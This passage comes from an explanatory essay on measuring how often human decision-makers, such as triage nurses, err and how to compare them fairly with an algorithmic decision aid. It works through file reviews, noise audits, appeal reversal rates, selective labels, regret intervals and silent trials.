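A team can also agree with its own earlier judgments but disagree with other reviewers. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, one expert team reviewed 25 patients twice, a year apart, and reached a kappa of 0.74, while the kappa between different reviewers was 0.24. Having one trusted consultant read all the files would hide this disagreement without resolving it.

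In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, pairs of reviewers rated 369 cases, and their kappas rose from between 0.14 and 0.33 to between 0.62 and 0.76 after they discussed cases and rated them again. The reviewers may have corrected each other's mistakes, or the less confident reviewer may have deferred to the more confident one, so the department should report the agreement its reviewers reached before discussion.

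Even when reviewers agree fairly well, the sensitivity estimate can vary widely depending on how their disagreements are counted. If the two reviewers each find nine sick patients and six of those are the same, kappa is 0.66, about what Klein and colleagues found for adverse events. Sensitivity is 69% if only the six patients both reviewers judged sick are counted, and 52% if all twelve patients judged sick by at least one reviewer are counted. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

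### Thin records and imperfect reference standards

Because the nurses missed so few patients relative to the 9,200 they did not flag, small error rates among reviewers do a surprising amount of damage. Let *s* be the reviewers' own sensitivity and *f* their own false positive rate. Then

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the reviewers recognize every sick patient but wrongly call 1% of healthy ones sick, about five of the nine patients they identified as sick are healthy. The true rate is then 0.8%, the nurses missed about 74 sick patients instead of 166, and their sensitivity is 76%. If the reviewers never call a healthy patient sick but recognize only 80% of the sick ones, the nurses missed about 207 and their sensitivity is 54%.

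The flagged files that the department mixed in can supply rough values for *s* and *f*. These values will probably make the reviewers look more accurate than they are, since an illness plain enough for a nurse to spot is also easier to recognize on paper. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which deals with people checking the output of language models, finds more generally that an analyst can correct for reviewers' error rates if they can be estimated from cases where the right answer is settled. It also finds that without such cases, one label per item is generally not enough to determine a single value for accuracy.

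Sparse records make past human performance look better than it was. A nurse who thinks a patient is fine takes fewer measurements and writes a shorter note, and the doctor who sees that patient hours later may do the same. The files of missed patients therefore tend to contain the least evidence that anything was wrong, so reviewers will overlook some of these cases and undercount the nurses' errors.

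Some files cannot be found. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement* reports that staff at three Mexican hospitals could not review 143 of 3,497 records, 64 of which were missing. The same proportion of the emergency department's sample would be about 20 files, more than twice the nine sick patients the reviewers found. If three of those 20 patients were sick, the total would rise to twelve. The department should report how many files it lost and what the result would be under a pessimistic assumption about them.

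The worst errors come from labels that repeat the old decision. Last year's diagnosis codes depend on whom the nurses flagged, as does the department's list of 240 patients, so searching the codes can't replace reading the files, though it would be much quicker. Reviewers who rely on the discharge summary make the same error in a way that is harder to notice. They need evidence that did not depend on the nurse's decision, such as results of blood tests done for another reason or records of admissions to another hospital.

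For conditions on which experts disagree, *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) lists a consensus of several experts, additional tests, or later outcomes where those are available as possible reference standards. All cost more than a single opinion, but the department can apply one to a random subset of files and use the result to correct the rest. Relying on single opinions alone can distort the measured performance of the decision aid as well as the human baseline. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found that inconsistent labels could change the measured performance of both people and AI systems, often by statistically significant margins.

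### Giving the same case to several people

A department that cannot establish the right answers can still check whether its nurses agree. It can run a noise audit, in which several nurses judge the same cases independently and the department measures how much their answers differ. Noise here means unwanted variation between people who are supposed to be interchangeable.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other put a dollar value on two to four cases each, all on the same day, without being told that the study was about consistency. The difference between each pair of employees' valuations was divided by their average, so that values of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the averages at the two firms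 were 48% and 60%. Staff with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

The best-known audit, described in the 2021 book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, took place at an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* (2021), the median difference between two underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%, and between two adjusters settling the same claim it was 43%. At 55%, one underwriter might ask for $7,250 and a colleague for $12,750. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they would expect between experts, and the median answer was 10%.

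When people disagree about the same case, at least one of them is wrong. If three of ten nurses would flag a patient and the other seven would not, at least three of the ten are wrong, whichever group is right. Averaging the minority's share over all cases gives a minimum error rate for the group. If that minimum is 12%, the nurses are right at most 88% of the time.

The audit also proves much less than people tend to assume. An error rate of 88% would fit the same results, because the larger camp could be wrong every time, and in unanimous cases all ten nurses could be wrong together. An audit also does not distinguish misses from false alarms. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Evan Nesterak that, for numerical judgments, mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. An audit measures noise but not bias.

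A supplier may argue that an aid will make decisions more consistent. It may well do so, since a fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. A policy of flagging nobody, for example, is consistent but misses every case that should be flagged. Removing noise improves accuracy if the average judgment stays the same, but an aid can also push everyone toward the same mistake.

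Sometimes an organization's existing records can serve as a noise audit. In an excerpt from their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) cite a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Because assignment was random, about the same share of each judge's applicants should have deserved asylum, given enough cases. Whatever that share was, the two judges' error rates must add up to at least 83%, an average of more than 41%. An emergency department where patients go to whichever nurse is free could compare its nurses' flagging rates in the same way, at almost no cost.

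Few medical studies have measured how much clinicians' judgments of the same case vary. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, screened about 2,000 papers and found 14 studies that characterized noise in doctors' decisions, none of which discussed the concept directly. In one, surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 cases on two occasions, and for 12 cases at least a fifth of the opinions had changed. Written cases leave out much of what a nurse notices in person, so an audit that uses them may overstate or understate how much nurses disagree at the triage desk.

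### Borrowed error rates and complaint counts

Reading 500 files twice is a lot of work, so managers will look for a number that already exists. The most respectable option is a published error rate from somewhere else. Yousef and colleagues note that estimates of pathologists' errors vary with the specialty, the mix of cases and the definition of an error. Rates can also vary widely within one task. Strategy+business, citing *Noise*, reports that radiologists reading mammograms miss anywhere from none to more than half of the cancers.

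Institutions differ as much as individuals do. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports that, in data from June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers (private companies that run plans for older Americans) refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing care overall, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. These are refusal rates, not error rates, and the insurers' patients may differ, but on this evidence it would be unwise to estimate one company's mistakes from another's. If the emergency department had borrowed a sensitivity of 80%, it would have assumed 60 missed patients, fewer than its own review can support. Borrowed figures are useful for planning how many files to read.

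Complaints are a worse record of missed diagnoses, because a patient has to discover the mistake, connect it to the visit and bother to write. If eight people complained about a missed diagnosis last year and managers took that as the number of misses, they would calculate the nurses' sensitivity as 97%. Reviews that begin with bad outcomes also leave out poor care that happened to end well, as Plaum and colleagues point out.

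### Why reversal rates on appeal mislead

Appeals look like a better source because an independent person has re-examined the decision. The most widely repeated figure from appeals comes from a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth uses the algorithm to override doctors while knowing that it has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs base that rate on their allegation that appeals reverse more than 90% of denials.

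The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. Applying the 90% reversal rate to all denials means assuming that people who appeal are typical of people who don't. People who appeal are more likely to have strong cases, supportive doctors and large bills, and those who thought the insurer was right had no reason to appeal.

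The inputs are doubtful as well. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, a different kind of insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients in Medicare Advantage appealed 11.5% of denied requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment) that year, and that insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the denials appealed. Appeals therefore overturned about 9% of all denials, at least in part. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the 90% allegation and suggests that the figure relates to the whole Medicare Advantage market. If so, the figure includes denials by insurers that may never have used the algorithm. The case is ongoing, and in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over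 internal records about the algorithm, Law360 reports.

A denial reversed on appeal was not always a mistake. It may have been reasonable given the original file, and reversed only because the doctor sent in a missing test result with the appeal. Reversal rates also depend on who appeals and under what rules. In 2025 they were 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*.

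The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) measured the same kind of decision properly, by reviewing a random sample of denials whether or not anyone had appealed. Pandya reports that the inspectors drew 250 prior authorization denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019, and that coding experts read every file and physicians read a subset. Thirteen percent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) gives the count as 33 out of 247, which implies a margin of error from roughly 10% to 18%.

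The inspectors' figure is about a sixth of the reversal rate on appeal five years later, but the two are compatible because the reversal rate covers only refusals that were appealed. The inspectors also found that 18% of refused payments had met the rules, and they traced most of those errors to people processing claims by hand. The human process therefore had its own error rate, which the lawsuit's 90% leaves out. The inspectors' sample contained only refusals, so it cannot show how often insurers paid for care they should have refused. An organization with only appeals data could do a similar review by drawing a few hundred refusals at random, including uncontested ones, and adding some approvals.

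## Comparing decisions when outcomes are known only for some cases

The emergency department could estimate its misses from old files because a patient whose illness a nurse overlooks usually leaves some trace, such as an admission the next day. In other settings the decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome, as when a judge jails a defendant or a doctor withholds the only test for a condition. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes this difficulty to the data coming from the same decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

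When some patients were never tested, it is safer to leave their outcomes blank and work out how much they could change the result than to count them as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), which uses sepsis as a test case, explains that if doctors test one group of patients less often than another, counting untested patients as healthy misclassifies more of that group's sick members. It also repeats the circular scoring in which the emergency department's nurses appear never to miss anyone.

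### Counting only the disagreements

Suppose the department runs the aid on last year's 10,000 records. The aid flags 1,000 patients, 500 of whom the nurses had flagged too.

| | Patients | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged only by the nurses | 300 | 40 | 260 |
| Flagged only by the aid | 500 | unknown | unknown |
| Flagged by neither | 8,700 | unknown | unknown |

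An analyst might begin by scoring the nurses and the aid separately. The nurses were right about the 240 sick patients they flagged and about every healthy patient among the 9,200 they did not flag, so they made between 240 and 9,440 correct decisions. The aid would have been right about the 200 sick patients in the first row, the 260 healthy ones in the second, and an unknown number in the remaining rows, so its total lies between 460 and 9,660. Subtracting the nurses' range from the aid's gives a difference of anywhere from 8,980 fewer correct decisions by the aid to 9,420 more, which is too wide to show which is better.

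Those two extremes are impossible. To reach −8,980, the analyst has to assume that all 8,700 patients in the last row were healthy when scoring the nurses and sick when scoring the aid. As in the earlier comparison with flagging nobody, patients whom the nurses and the aid treat alike cancel out, so only the 800 on whom they disagree affect the difference.

Among the 300 patients flagged only by the nurses, the aid was right about 260 and the nurses about 40, which puts the aid 220 ahead. Write *s* for the number of sick patients among the 500 whom only the aid flagged. The aid was right about *s* of them and the nurses about 500 − *s*, so

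aid's correct decisions − nurses' correct decisions = 220 + *s* − (500 − *s*) = 2*s* − 280

Since *s* can be anything from 0 to 500, the difference lies between −280 and +720. The range is now 1,000 decisions wide instead of 18,400, without the department collecting any new data.

The aid makes more correct decisions than the nurses if *s* is above 140, or 28% of the 500. The threshold is lower if misses matter more than false alarms. The aid would find *s* − 40 extra cases and raise 240 − *s* extra false alarms, so if the department would accept nine false alarms to find one more case, the aid is worth using when *s* is above 60. The department then needs to know only whether more than 12% of these 500 people were sick, rather than the condition of all 9,200 people whose outcomes were unknown.

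The aid's relative sensitivity is (200 + *s*) / 240, which ranges from 0.83 to 2.92. Any sick people among the 8,700 would shrink the gap in percentage points but could not reverse it.

Outside evidence on total misses narrows the range further. The file review estimated that the nurses missed about 166 patients, and the 500 cannot contain more sick patients than the nurses missed. With 166 misses, the best possible result for the aid falls from +720 to +52. With 312, the top of the review's 95% interval, it is +344. It would therefore be hard for the aid to make more correct decisions than the nurses, but at an exchange rate of nine it needs to find only 60 of the 166.

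### The regret interval

Guerdan and colleagues state the method so that it works for any measure of performance. They use "regret" to mean the difference in performance between two ways of deciding. The name is confusing because a positive regret in accuracy means that the new way is better. Let *d* be 1 if the existing process flags a patient, *t* be 1 if the aid does, and *y* be 1 if the patient is sick, and let each be 0 otherwise. Then v<sub>y</sub>(t, d) is the share of all patients with that combination. For example, v<sub>1</sub>(0, 1) is the share who were sick and flagged only by the nurses, which is 0.004.

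The records reveal every share with *d* = 1. For *d* = 0 they reveal only totals, such as v<sub>1</sub>(1, 0) + v<sub>0</sub>(1, 0) = 0.05, because 500 patients in 10,000 fall in that row. Call any way of dividing those totals into sick and healthy a completion, and let *m* be the measure of interest. The wasteful interval lets each side choose its own completion:

lowest *m*(aid) − highest *m*(nurses), up to highest *m*(aid) − lowest *m*(nurses)

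The regret interval makes both sides share one completion:

lowest value of [*m*(aid) − *m*(nurses)], up to its highest value

For accuracy, the expression in square brackets is

v<sub>1</sub>(1, 0) + v<sub>0</sub>(0, 1) − v<sub>1</sub>(0, 1) − v<sub>0</sub>(1, 0)

The term for patients whom neither side flagged cancels in the subtraction. In the emergency department, the difference runs from −0.028 to +0.072, which is −280 to +720 as a share of 10,000. Guerdan and colleagues prove that cancelling this term narrows the interval more when there is more uncertainty about those patients. For the department, the interval narrows by twice 8,700 on the count scale, because the wider interval counts their uncertainty once for each side.

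Comparing the nurses and the aid directly does not reduce the uncertainty about the share of flags that turn out to be right, because patients whom neither flagged don't enter that calculation. The nurses' share is 30% and the aid's is between 20% and 70%, so the aid's share could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower to 40 points higher.

The interval's width depends on the share of patients whom the aid would flag but the existing process did not, so another ten years of files would reduce only the sampling error around each end.

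### A test on health program enrollment

Guerdan and colleagues tried the method on a program that gives extra care to high-risk patients. Doctors decided whom to enroll after seeing the patient and a risk score, so the existing process already used a decision aid. The alternative was to enroll everyone above the 55th percentile of predicted cost, without a doctor's judgment. The data were about 48,000 synthetic records that preserve the averages and correlations of real ones.

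The doctors had enrolled only about 1% of patients, so the interval would have been too wide to be useful without strong assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues therefore built a smaller dataset from all 452 enrolled patients and 2,000 of the others, which raised the enrollment rate to 18%. They also assumed that the risk among patients left out of the program was within a factor of 1.2 of the risk among enrolled patients with similar records.

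The next comparison used the share of left-out patients who did not need the program. The score alone did worse than the doctors in every subgroup except White patients under 65, where the regret interval included zero. With the wasteful interval, that conclusion held only for patients aged 65 and over. The score alone also did worse when leaving out a patient who needed the program was counted as ten times as bad as enrolling one who did not.

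The exercise shows that the direct comparison can settle a question that the separate one leaves open. It is much weaker evidence about the program, and Guerdan and colleagues say it is not a conclusive assessment. The data were synthetic, the enrollment rate was artificial, and the result depends on the factor of 1.2, which cannot be confirmed from the records. An agency that selects 1% of its cases can expect its own interval to be nearly useless until it adds information from elsewhere.

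### Changes whose effect is already on record

The department could replace the nurses' judgment with the aid's, flag a patient only when both the nurses and the aid would, or flag a patient when either would. The table compares each rule with the nurses alone, assuming the nurses would flag the same patients as before.

| Rule | Extra true cases | Extra false alarms | Change in correct decisions | Worth it at nine false alarms per case? |
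|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid decides alone | *s* − 40 | 240 − *s* | −280 to +720 | If *s* is above 60 |
| Flag if both agree | −40 | −260 | +220 | No |
| Flag if either does | *s* | 500 − *s* | −500 to +500 | If *s* is above 50 |

Requiring the aid to agree with the nurses affects only patients whom the nurses had flagged, so the department knows every outcome it needs. The rule would certainly produce 220 more correct decisions, but the department should still reject it because it would avoid only 6.5 false alarms for each additional sick patient it missed.

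Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, search systematically for improvements that hold whatever the missing outcomes are. In their setting the existing process is itself an algorithm, and they judge it on its accuracy for each of two groups of people and on how evenly it selects from them. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other does at least as well on all three measures and better on one. Missing outcomes make it hard to tell whether the existing algorithm is on the frontier, because its accuracy and that of every alternative are uncertain.

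Checking every possible set of missing outcomes would be impractical, but Liu and colleagues prove that one set is enough. They fill in each missing outcome with the existing algorithm's own decision, which counts that decision as correct. No other assumption makes the existing algorithm harder to beat. If an alternative still improves accuracy for both groups without selecting less evenly between them, it does so under every other assumption too. They can also calculate the largest improvement guaranteed for both groups.

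This is the same as counting untested patients as healthy, which was a mistake as an estimate but is useful as a worst case. In the emergency department, it means setting *s* to 0, which leaves the aid 280 correct decisions behind, so the aid's advantage is not guaranteed. This is to be expected, because every patient whom only the aid flagged then counts as a false alarm.

An agency could use the method to replace one scoring rule with another, but not to assess nurses, because they do not follow a fixed rule based on recorded information. The method also requires some recorded outcomes, both good and bad, for every type of case. The agency can check this in its own records, which would contain no outcomes for a type of patient whom nobody ever tests. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data. To get a single estimate instead of a range, they have to assume that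 cases with missing outcomes resemble cases with recorded outcomes and the same characteristics, which is in doubt when people choose whom to test.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Bounds stay wide when nobody learns what would have happened in the other cases. But some judges release more people than others, so a defendant whom one judge would jail may go before another who releases similar people. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses those differences to build a test called contraction.

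Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants, assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 fail to appear. An analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, so none have to be guessed. The analyst then has the algorithm detain the 100 it rates riskiest, which leaves 800 released, as many as the strict judge. If 50 of the 100 detained had failed to appear, 100 failures remain, ten fewer than the strict judge had at the same release rate.

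The 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained, so the test measures the algorithm combined with that judge's decisions. It cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judge would detain. It also depends heavily on the few most lenient judges and is unreliable if they have handled few cases.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how much an algorithm could improve bail decisions in New York. In one simulation, crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or the share jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

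These effects are large, and the method handles selective labels far better than scoring an algorithm on released defendants does. But the effects are the upper ends of the results from a simulation in which the algorithm's ranking determines who goes to jail, so they are estimates for the algorithm alone, not for judges who use it as an aid.

To use this approach, an ordinary agency needs several people making the same decision, a rota or queue that assigns cases without regard to their content, clear differences in leniency among staff, and a record of who made each decision. Guerdan and colleagues could not use it on the enrollment program because their data did not identify the doctors. Adding a staff identifier to each record takes little work, and an agency can do it years before anyone proposes an aid.

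The emergency department might meet these conditions if patients see whichever nurse is free. Suppose it divides its nurses into a stricter half and a more generous half, and each half saw 5,000 patients.

| | Flagged | Sick | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter nurses | 260 | 95 | 165 |
| More generous nurses | 540 | 145 | 395 |

If the two sets of patients were alike, the stricter nurses' patients also included at least about 145 who were sick. The stricter nurses found 95, so they missed at least 50, and their sensitivity was at most 66%. Chance alone could move the gap of 50 by about 30 either way. The whole department had at least 290 sick patients and a sensitivity of at most 83%, which is consistent with the review's estimate of 59%. The comparison sets almost no upper limit on misses, because nobody checked the condition of the 4,460 patients the generous nurses passed over.

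The generous nurses raised 230 more false alarms than the stricter ones and found 50 more cases, or 4.6 false alarms per extra case. If the department accepts up to nine false alarms for each extra case, it would gain by getting its stricter nurses to behave like the generous ones. It could do that without buying anything, and it should compare the aid with that option too.

The comparison fails if the two groups of patients were not alike. For example, experienced nurses may take the patients who arrive by ambulance and also be quicker to flag. The department can check for this by comparing patients' age, arrival time and main complaint across nurses. Large differences mean the allocation was not random, but similar averages do not prove that it was.

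A second kind of failure is harder to see. It occurs when nurses affect the recorded outcome in ways other than the decision to flag. If nurses who flag more patients also order more blood tests, some of their extra cases may come from the tests. Guerdan and colleagues simulated this problem and found that the true difference could fall outside their intervals. When they simulated staff who hardly differed in strictness, the intervals were wide but still correct. Sometimes the failure produces a contradiction, with one nurse's records implying more sick patients than another's allow, but more often the records show no sign of it.

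Lenient staff also provide no information about cases that everyone decides the same way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes recording the shared decision as the outcome when there is reason to think that people agree because they are right. That may be sensible for training an algorithm, but not for comparing the algorithm with the staff, because it would assume that the staff are right whenever they all agree.

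### Caution or skill

Nurses who flag more patients may be more cautious, or they may be worse at telling who is sick. Managers can correct excessive caution by agreeing on how many false alarms to accept for each additional sick patient caught. But a nurse who cannot tell sick patients from healthy ones needs training or better information, which an aid might supply.

Randomly allocating patients to doctors helps separate skill from caution. If doctors see similar patients and differ only in caution, those who flag more patients should miss fewer cases, so a doctor who flags more and also misses more must be less skilled. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu applied this reasoning to radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied testing for heart attacks, using differences between hospital shifts in how readily doctors ordered tests. They found that doctors tested many low-risk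 patients and failed to test many high-risk ones, and caution cannot explain both. *Statistical tests for replacing human decision makers with algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cites both studies as evidence that differences in preference do not fully explain how doctors perform.

Differences in caution between people can make them look worse than they are when compared with an algorithm. Researchers often compare an algorithm's curve, which plots its sensitivity at each false positive rate, with a single point for the average doctor. For example, an algorithm might reach a sensitivity of 40% at a false positive rate of 5%, 78% at 25%, and 90% at 45%. If one doctor matches the algorithm at its first setting and another matches it at its last, their average is a sensitivity of 65% at a false positive rate of 25%. The algorithm then seems 13 points better, although it is no better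 than either doctor. Feng and colleagues include the New York bail study among those whose results could partly reflect this effect.

Feng and colleagues propose comparing the algorithm with each person separately, allowing for sampling error. They used data from a Chinese program of free health checks before pregnancy, which recorded doctors' predictions of abnormal births and how the pregnancies ended. False positive rates varied widely among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, averaging 24% with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The researchers concluded that their algorithm outperformed 46.1% of doctors. Replacing only those doctors with the algorithm raised overall sensitivity by 46.6% and reduced the false positive rate by 10.1%.

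The analysis assumes that each doctor applies one threshold to everybody. A doctor who is more cautious with older mothers could look less accurate than one who isn't, without being any worse at judging risk. An agency would also need many cases for each decision-maker. If a nurse sees 1,000 patients a year and about 41 are sick, the estimate of the nurse's sensitivity has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 15 percentage points, so a ranking of nurses after one year would mostly reflect chance.

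Rambachan developed another approach, applied to bail judges, that looks for choices no exchange rate could justify. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95% of one group of defendants, and 20% of the group are released and fail to appear. If everyone in the jailed 5% would also have failed, the group's failure rate would be 25%, so it can be no higher than that. A strict judge who sees similar defendants releases only 60% of the group, and 9% of the group are released and fail. That leaves at most 16% of the group who would have failed but whom the strict judge jailed, so at most 40% of the people that judge jailed would have failed.

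If the strict judge also releases defendants from a second group, half of whom fail to appear, the judge has made a mistake, however strict the judge means to be. Jailing some of the second group in place of some of the first would prevent more failures to appear without jailing more people. This holds only if jail does equal harm to both groups and failure to appear is the judge's only concern, so an agency should ask its staff what they were trying to prevent before it draws conclusions.

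Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) extended this work to people who already use an aid. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they developed ways to measure whether people who override an algorithm improve on its decisions, even when outcomes are known only for some cases.

### Limiting what the records leave out

Many agencies do not assign cases to staff at random and have too few staff to compare. They can still narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on how much their staff know beyond what is in the records.

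The strongest version assumes that staff know nothing beyond what is in the file. In the emergency department, 40% of the patients flagged by both the nurses and the aid were sick. If the 500 patients flagged only by the aid had the same rate of sickness, 200 would be sick and the aid would make 120 more correct decisions than the nurses. But a nurse saw each of those 500 patients and decided not to flag them, perhaps because of something the file didn't record, such as how they walked in. So their true rate is probably lower than 40%.

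A weaker version sets a limit, usually written Λ (lambda). In the form that Guerdan and colleagues use, the odds that a sick patient gets flagged may differ by at most a factor of Λ from the odds for all patients with the same records. The share of unflagged patients who are sick is therefore between 1/Λ and Λ times the share among similar patients whom the nurses flagged. The results below treat the aid's patients as one group of similar people.

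| Limit (Λ) | Sick among the 500 | Aid's correct decisions compared with the nurses' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | +120 |
| 1.2 | 167 to 240 | +53 to +200 |
| 2 | 100 to 400 | −80 to +520 |

We can test each conclusion by finding how large Λ can get before the conclusion changes. The claim that the aid makes more correct decisions holds until Λ passes 1.43, because *s* could then fall below 140. The claim that it is worth using at an exchange rate of nine holds until Λ reaches 3.3. Guerdan and colleagues ran this check on simulated data and found that a difference in sensitivity held up to a limit of 2.3 with the regret interval, but only to 1.4 with the wasteful interval.

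A department cannot determine the right value of Λ from its records. One rough guide is to hide a variable that staff clearly use, such as blood pressure, and see how far the estimated rates move. If hiding it changes them by a factor of 1.5, a limit of 1.2 on the effect of everything the records leave out looks too low. The file review is a better guide. It estimated 166 misses in total, so even if the aid flagged all of those patients, the factor would have to be at least 1.2. If the aid flagged half of them, the factor would be 2.4, and a limit of 1.2 would be too low.

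Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, replace the single limit with a statistical model of the hidden information. Their data covered 165,055 nonviolent cases in a large American city, in which judges either released defendants without payment or set bail. Each case had 64 recorded characteristics, and the model added one more to represent anything else the judge noticed, such as the defendant's demeanor. The model gives more weight to plausible values of this hidden factor, rules out values that conflict with the data, and produces a range for how many defendants would fail to appear under a new policy.

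To test the model, Jung and colleagues used these cases to create realistic datasets with every outcome known, then hid some of the outcomes. The method recovered the true effects under a variety of conditions and did better than older techniques. They also found that an algorithm can often rank people correctly by risk even when its risk estimates are off. That is encouraging for an agency with a fixed number of places, which mainly needs the ranking.

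The researchers' problem was easier than the emergency department's, however, because defendants who pay bail may also fail to appear, so the researchers had some outcomes for both decisions. The department has no outcomes for patients whom the nurses did not flag. A simulation also cannot establish that real judges' private information behaves like the hidden factor in the model.

The output will not show whether the assumed limit is wrong. In a simulation, Guerdan and colleagues set the limit at 1.4. Their intervals contained the true value as long as the real factor stayed within that limit and missed it when the factor was larger, without becoming wider or looking unusual. An agency can detect the failure only by obtaining some of the missing outcomes, which for the department means following up a random sample of the 500 patients whom only the aid flagged.

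Where follow-up is impossible, experts can judge what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such judgments for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. The paper argues that testing a model only on patients with observed outcomes is not enough, but it does not produce one corrected set of outcomes. An agency could ask several experts for the lowest and highest plausible outcome rates among its unknown cases, then check whether its decision changes between them. The experts may share the beliefs that led to the original decisions, so their range should be wider than feels necessary.

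## Running the aid silently beside the existing process

The old files cannot show how many of the 500 patients flagged only by the aid were sick, but the department can find this out for new patients with a silent trial, also called shadow mode. The aid scores each patient on arrival, treating staff never see the score, and reviewers later establish who had the condition. The nurses and the aid judge the same patients at the same moment, so the trial also gives the department a baseline for how well the nurses do without the aid.

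### Setting up the trial

Technicians first connect the aid to the live records, and managers choose when it runs. The nurses decide at the end of triage, so the aid should score patients then, using only what is on the record at that point. If it runs an hour later, it can use blood tests that a doctor ordered because a nurse was worried, and part of its apparent skill will come from the nurse's judgment. The software should store the inputs, score, version number and time for every patient. When the data feed fails and the aid produces no score, the department should count the patient as not flagged, because in real use the nurse would have had no warning.

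Next, the department hides the aid's output from triage staff. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Toronto children's hospital did this for a model that reads kidney ultrasounds. A separate research team recorded the predictions while the clinical team looked after patients as usual. Anyone who knows which patients the aid flags, such as a doctor on the project's steering group, should stay off triage shifts. Nurses will probably know about the trial and may take more care because somebody will check their decisions, which would make the baseline look better than ordinary practice. Managers can roughly check for this by comparing how often nurses flag patients before and during the trial.

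The model version and the threshold (the score above which the aid flags a patient) then have to stay fixed. If the supplier updates the model halfway, the department ends up with half-sized trials of two different products. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing the results will tend to pick the one that happened to do best on those patients. Silent running is still a good way to choose a threshold, and McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list this among the uses of such trials in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. The department can spend the first month or two choosing the threshold, then fix it and count only patients who arrive afterward.

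The trial's length depends mainly on how many sick patients the nurses or the aid, but not both, would flag, because only these patients help to tell the two apart. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* (Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe, 2002) bases the planning of such comparisons on the confidence interval for relative accuracy, and covers studies in which researchers can establish the true condition only of people who test positive. If the aid alone finds two sick patients for every one that the nurses alone find, the trial needs about 70 patients found by only one of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten a month, that takes seven months, but a full year is safer because illness and staffing vary with the seasons.

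Managers should write down the length of the silent run in advance, along with the reasons that would justify stopping early. If they test the results five times at the usual 5% level and stop as soon as the difference looks significant, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a winner even when the nurses and the aid are equally good. A broken data feed is a good reason to stop, but a promising interim result is one only if the plan set a stricter cut-off for it.

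Reviewers then assess every patient whom the nurses or the aid flagged, without knowing which of them flagged the patient. The precautions are the same as for a review of old files, including mixing in some patients whom neither flagged. Blinding is especially important here because reviewers may have opinions about the software. The FDA's 2007 final guidance on diagnostic tests includes a similar protection in its definition of a reference standard, which requires that the standard not take the new test's result into account.

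Patients also need the same follow-up whether the nurses or the aid flagged them. A doctor examined everyone the nurses flagged, but a patient flagged only by the aid may have gone home with a two-line note on file. Reviewers who rely only on the files will miss some of these patients' illnesses and undercount the aid's successes. The department can reduce this bias by phoning every flagged patient after a week and checking each one for later admissions.

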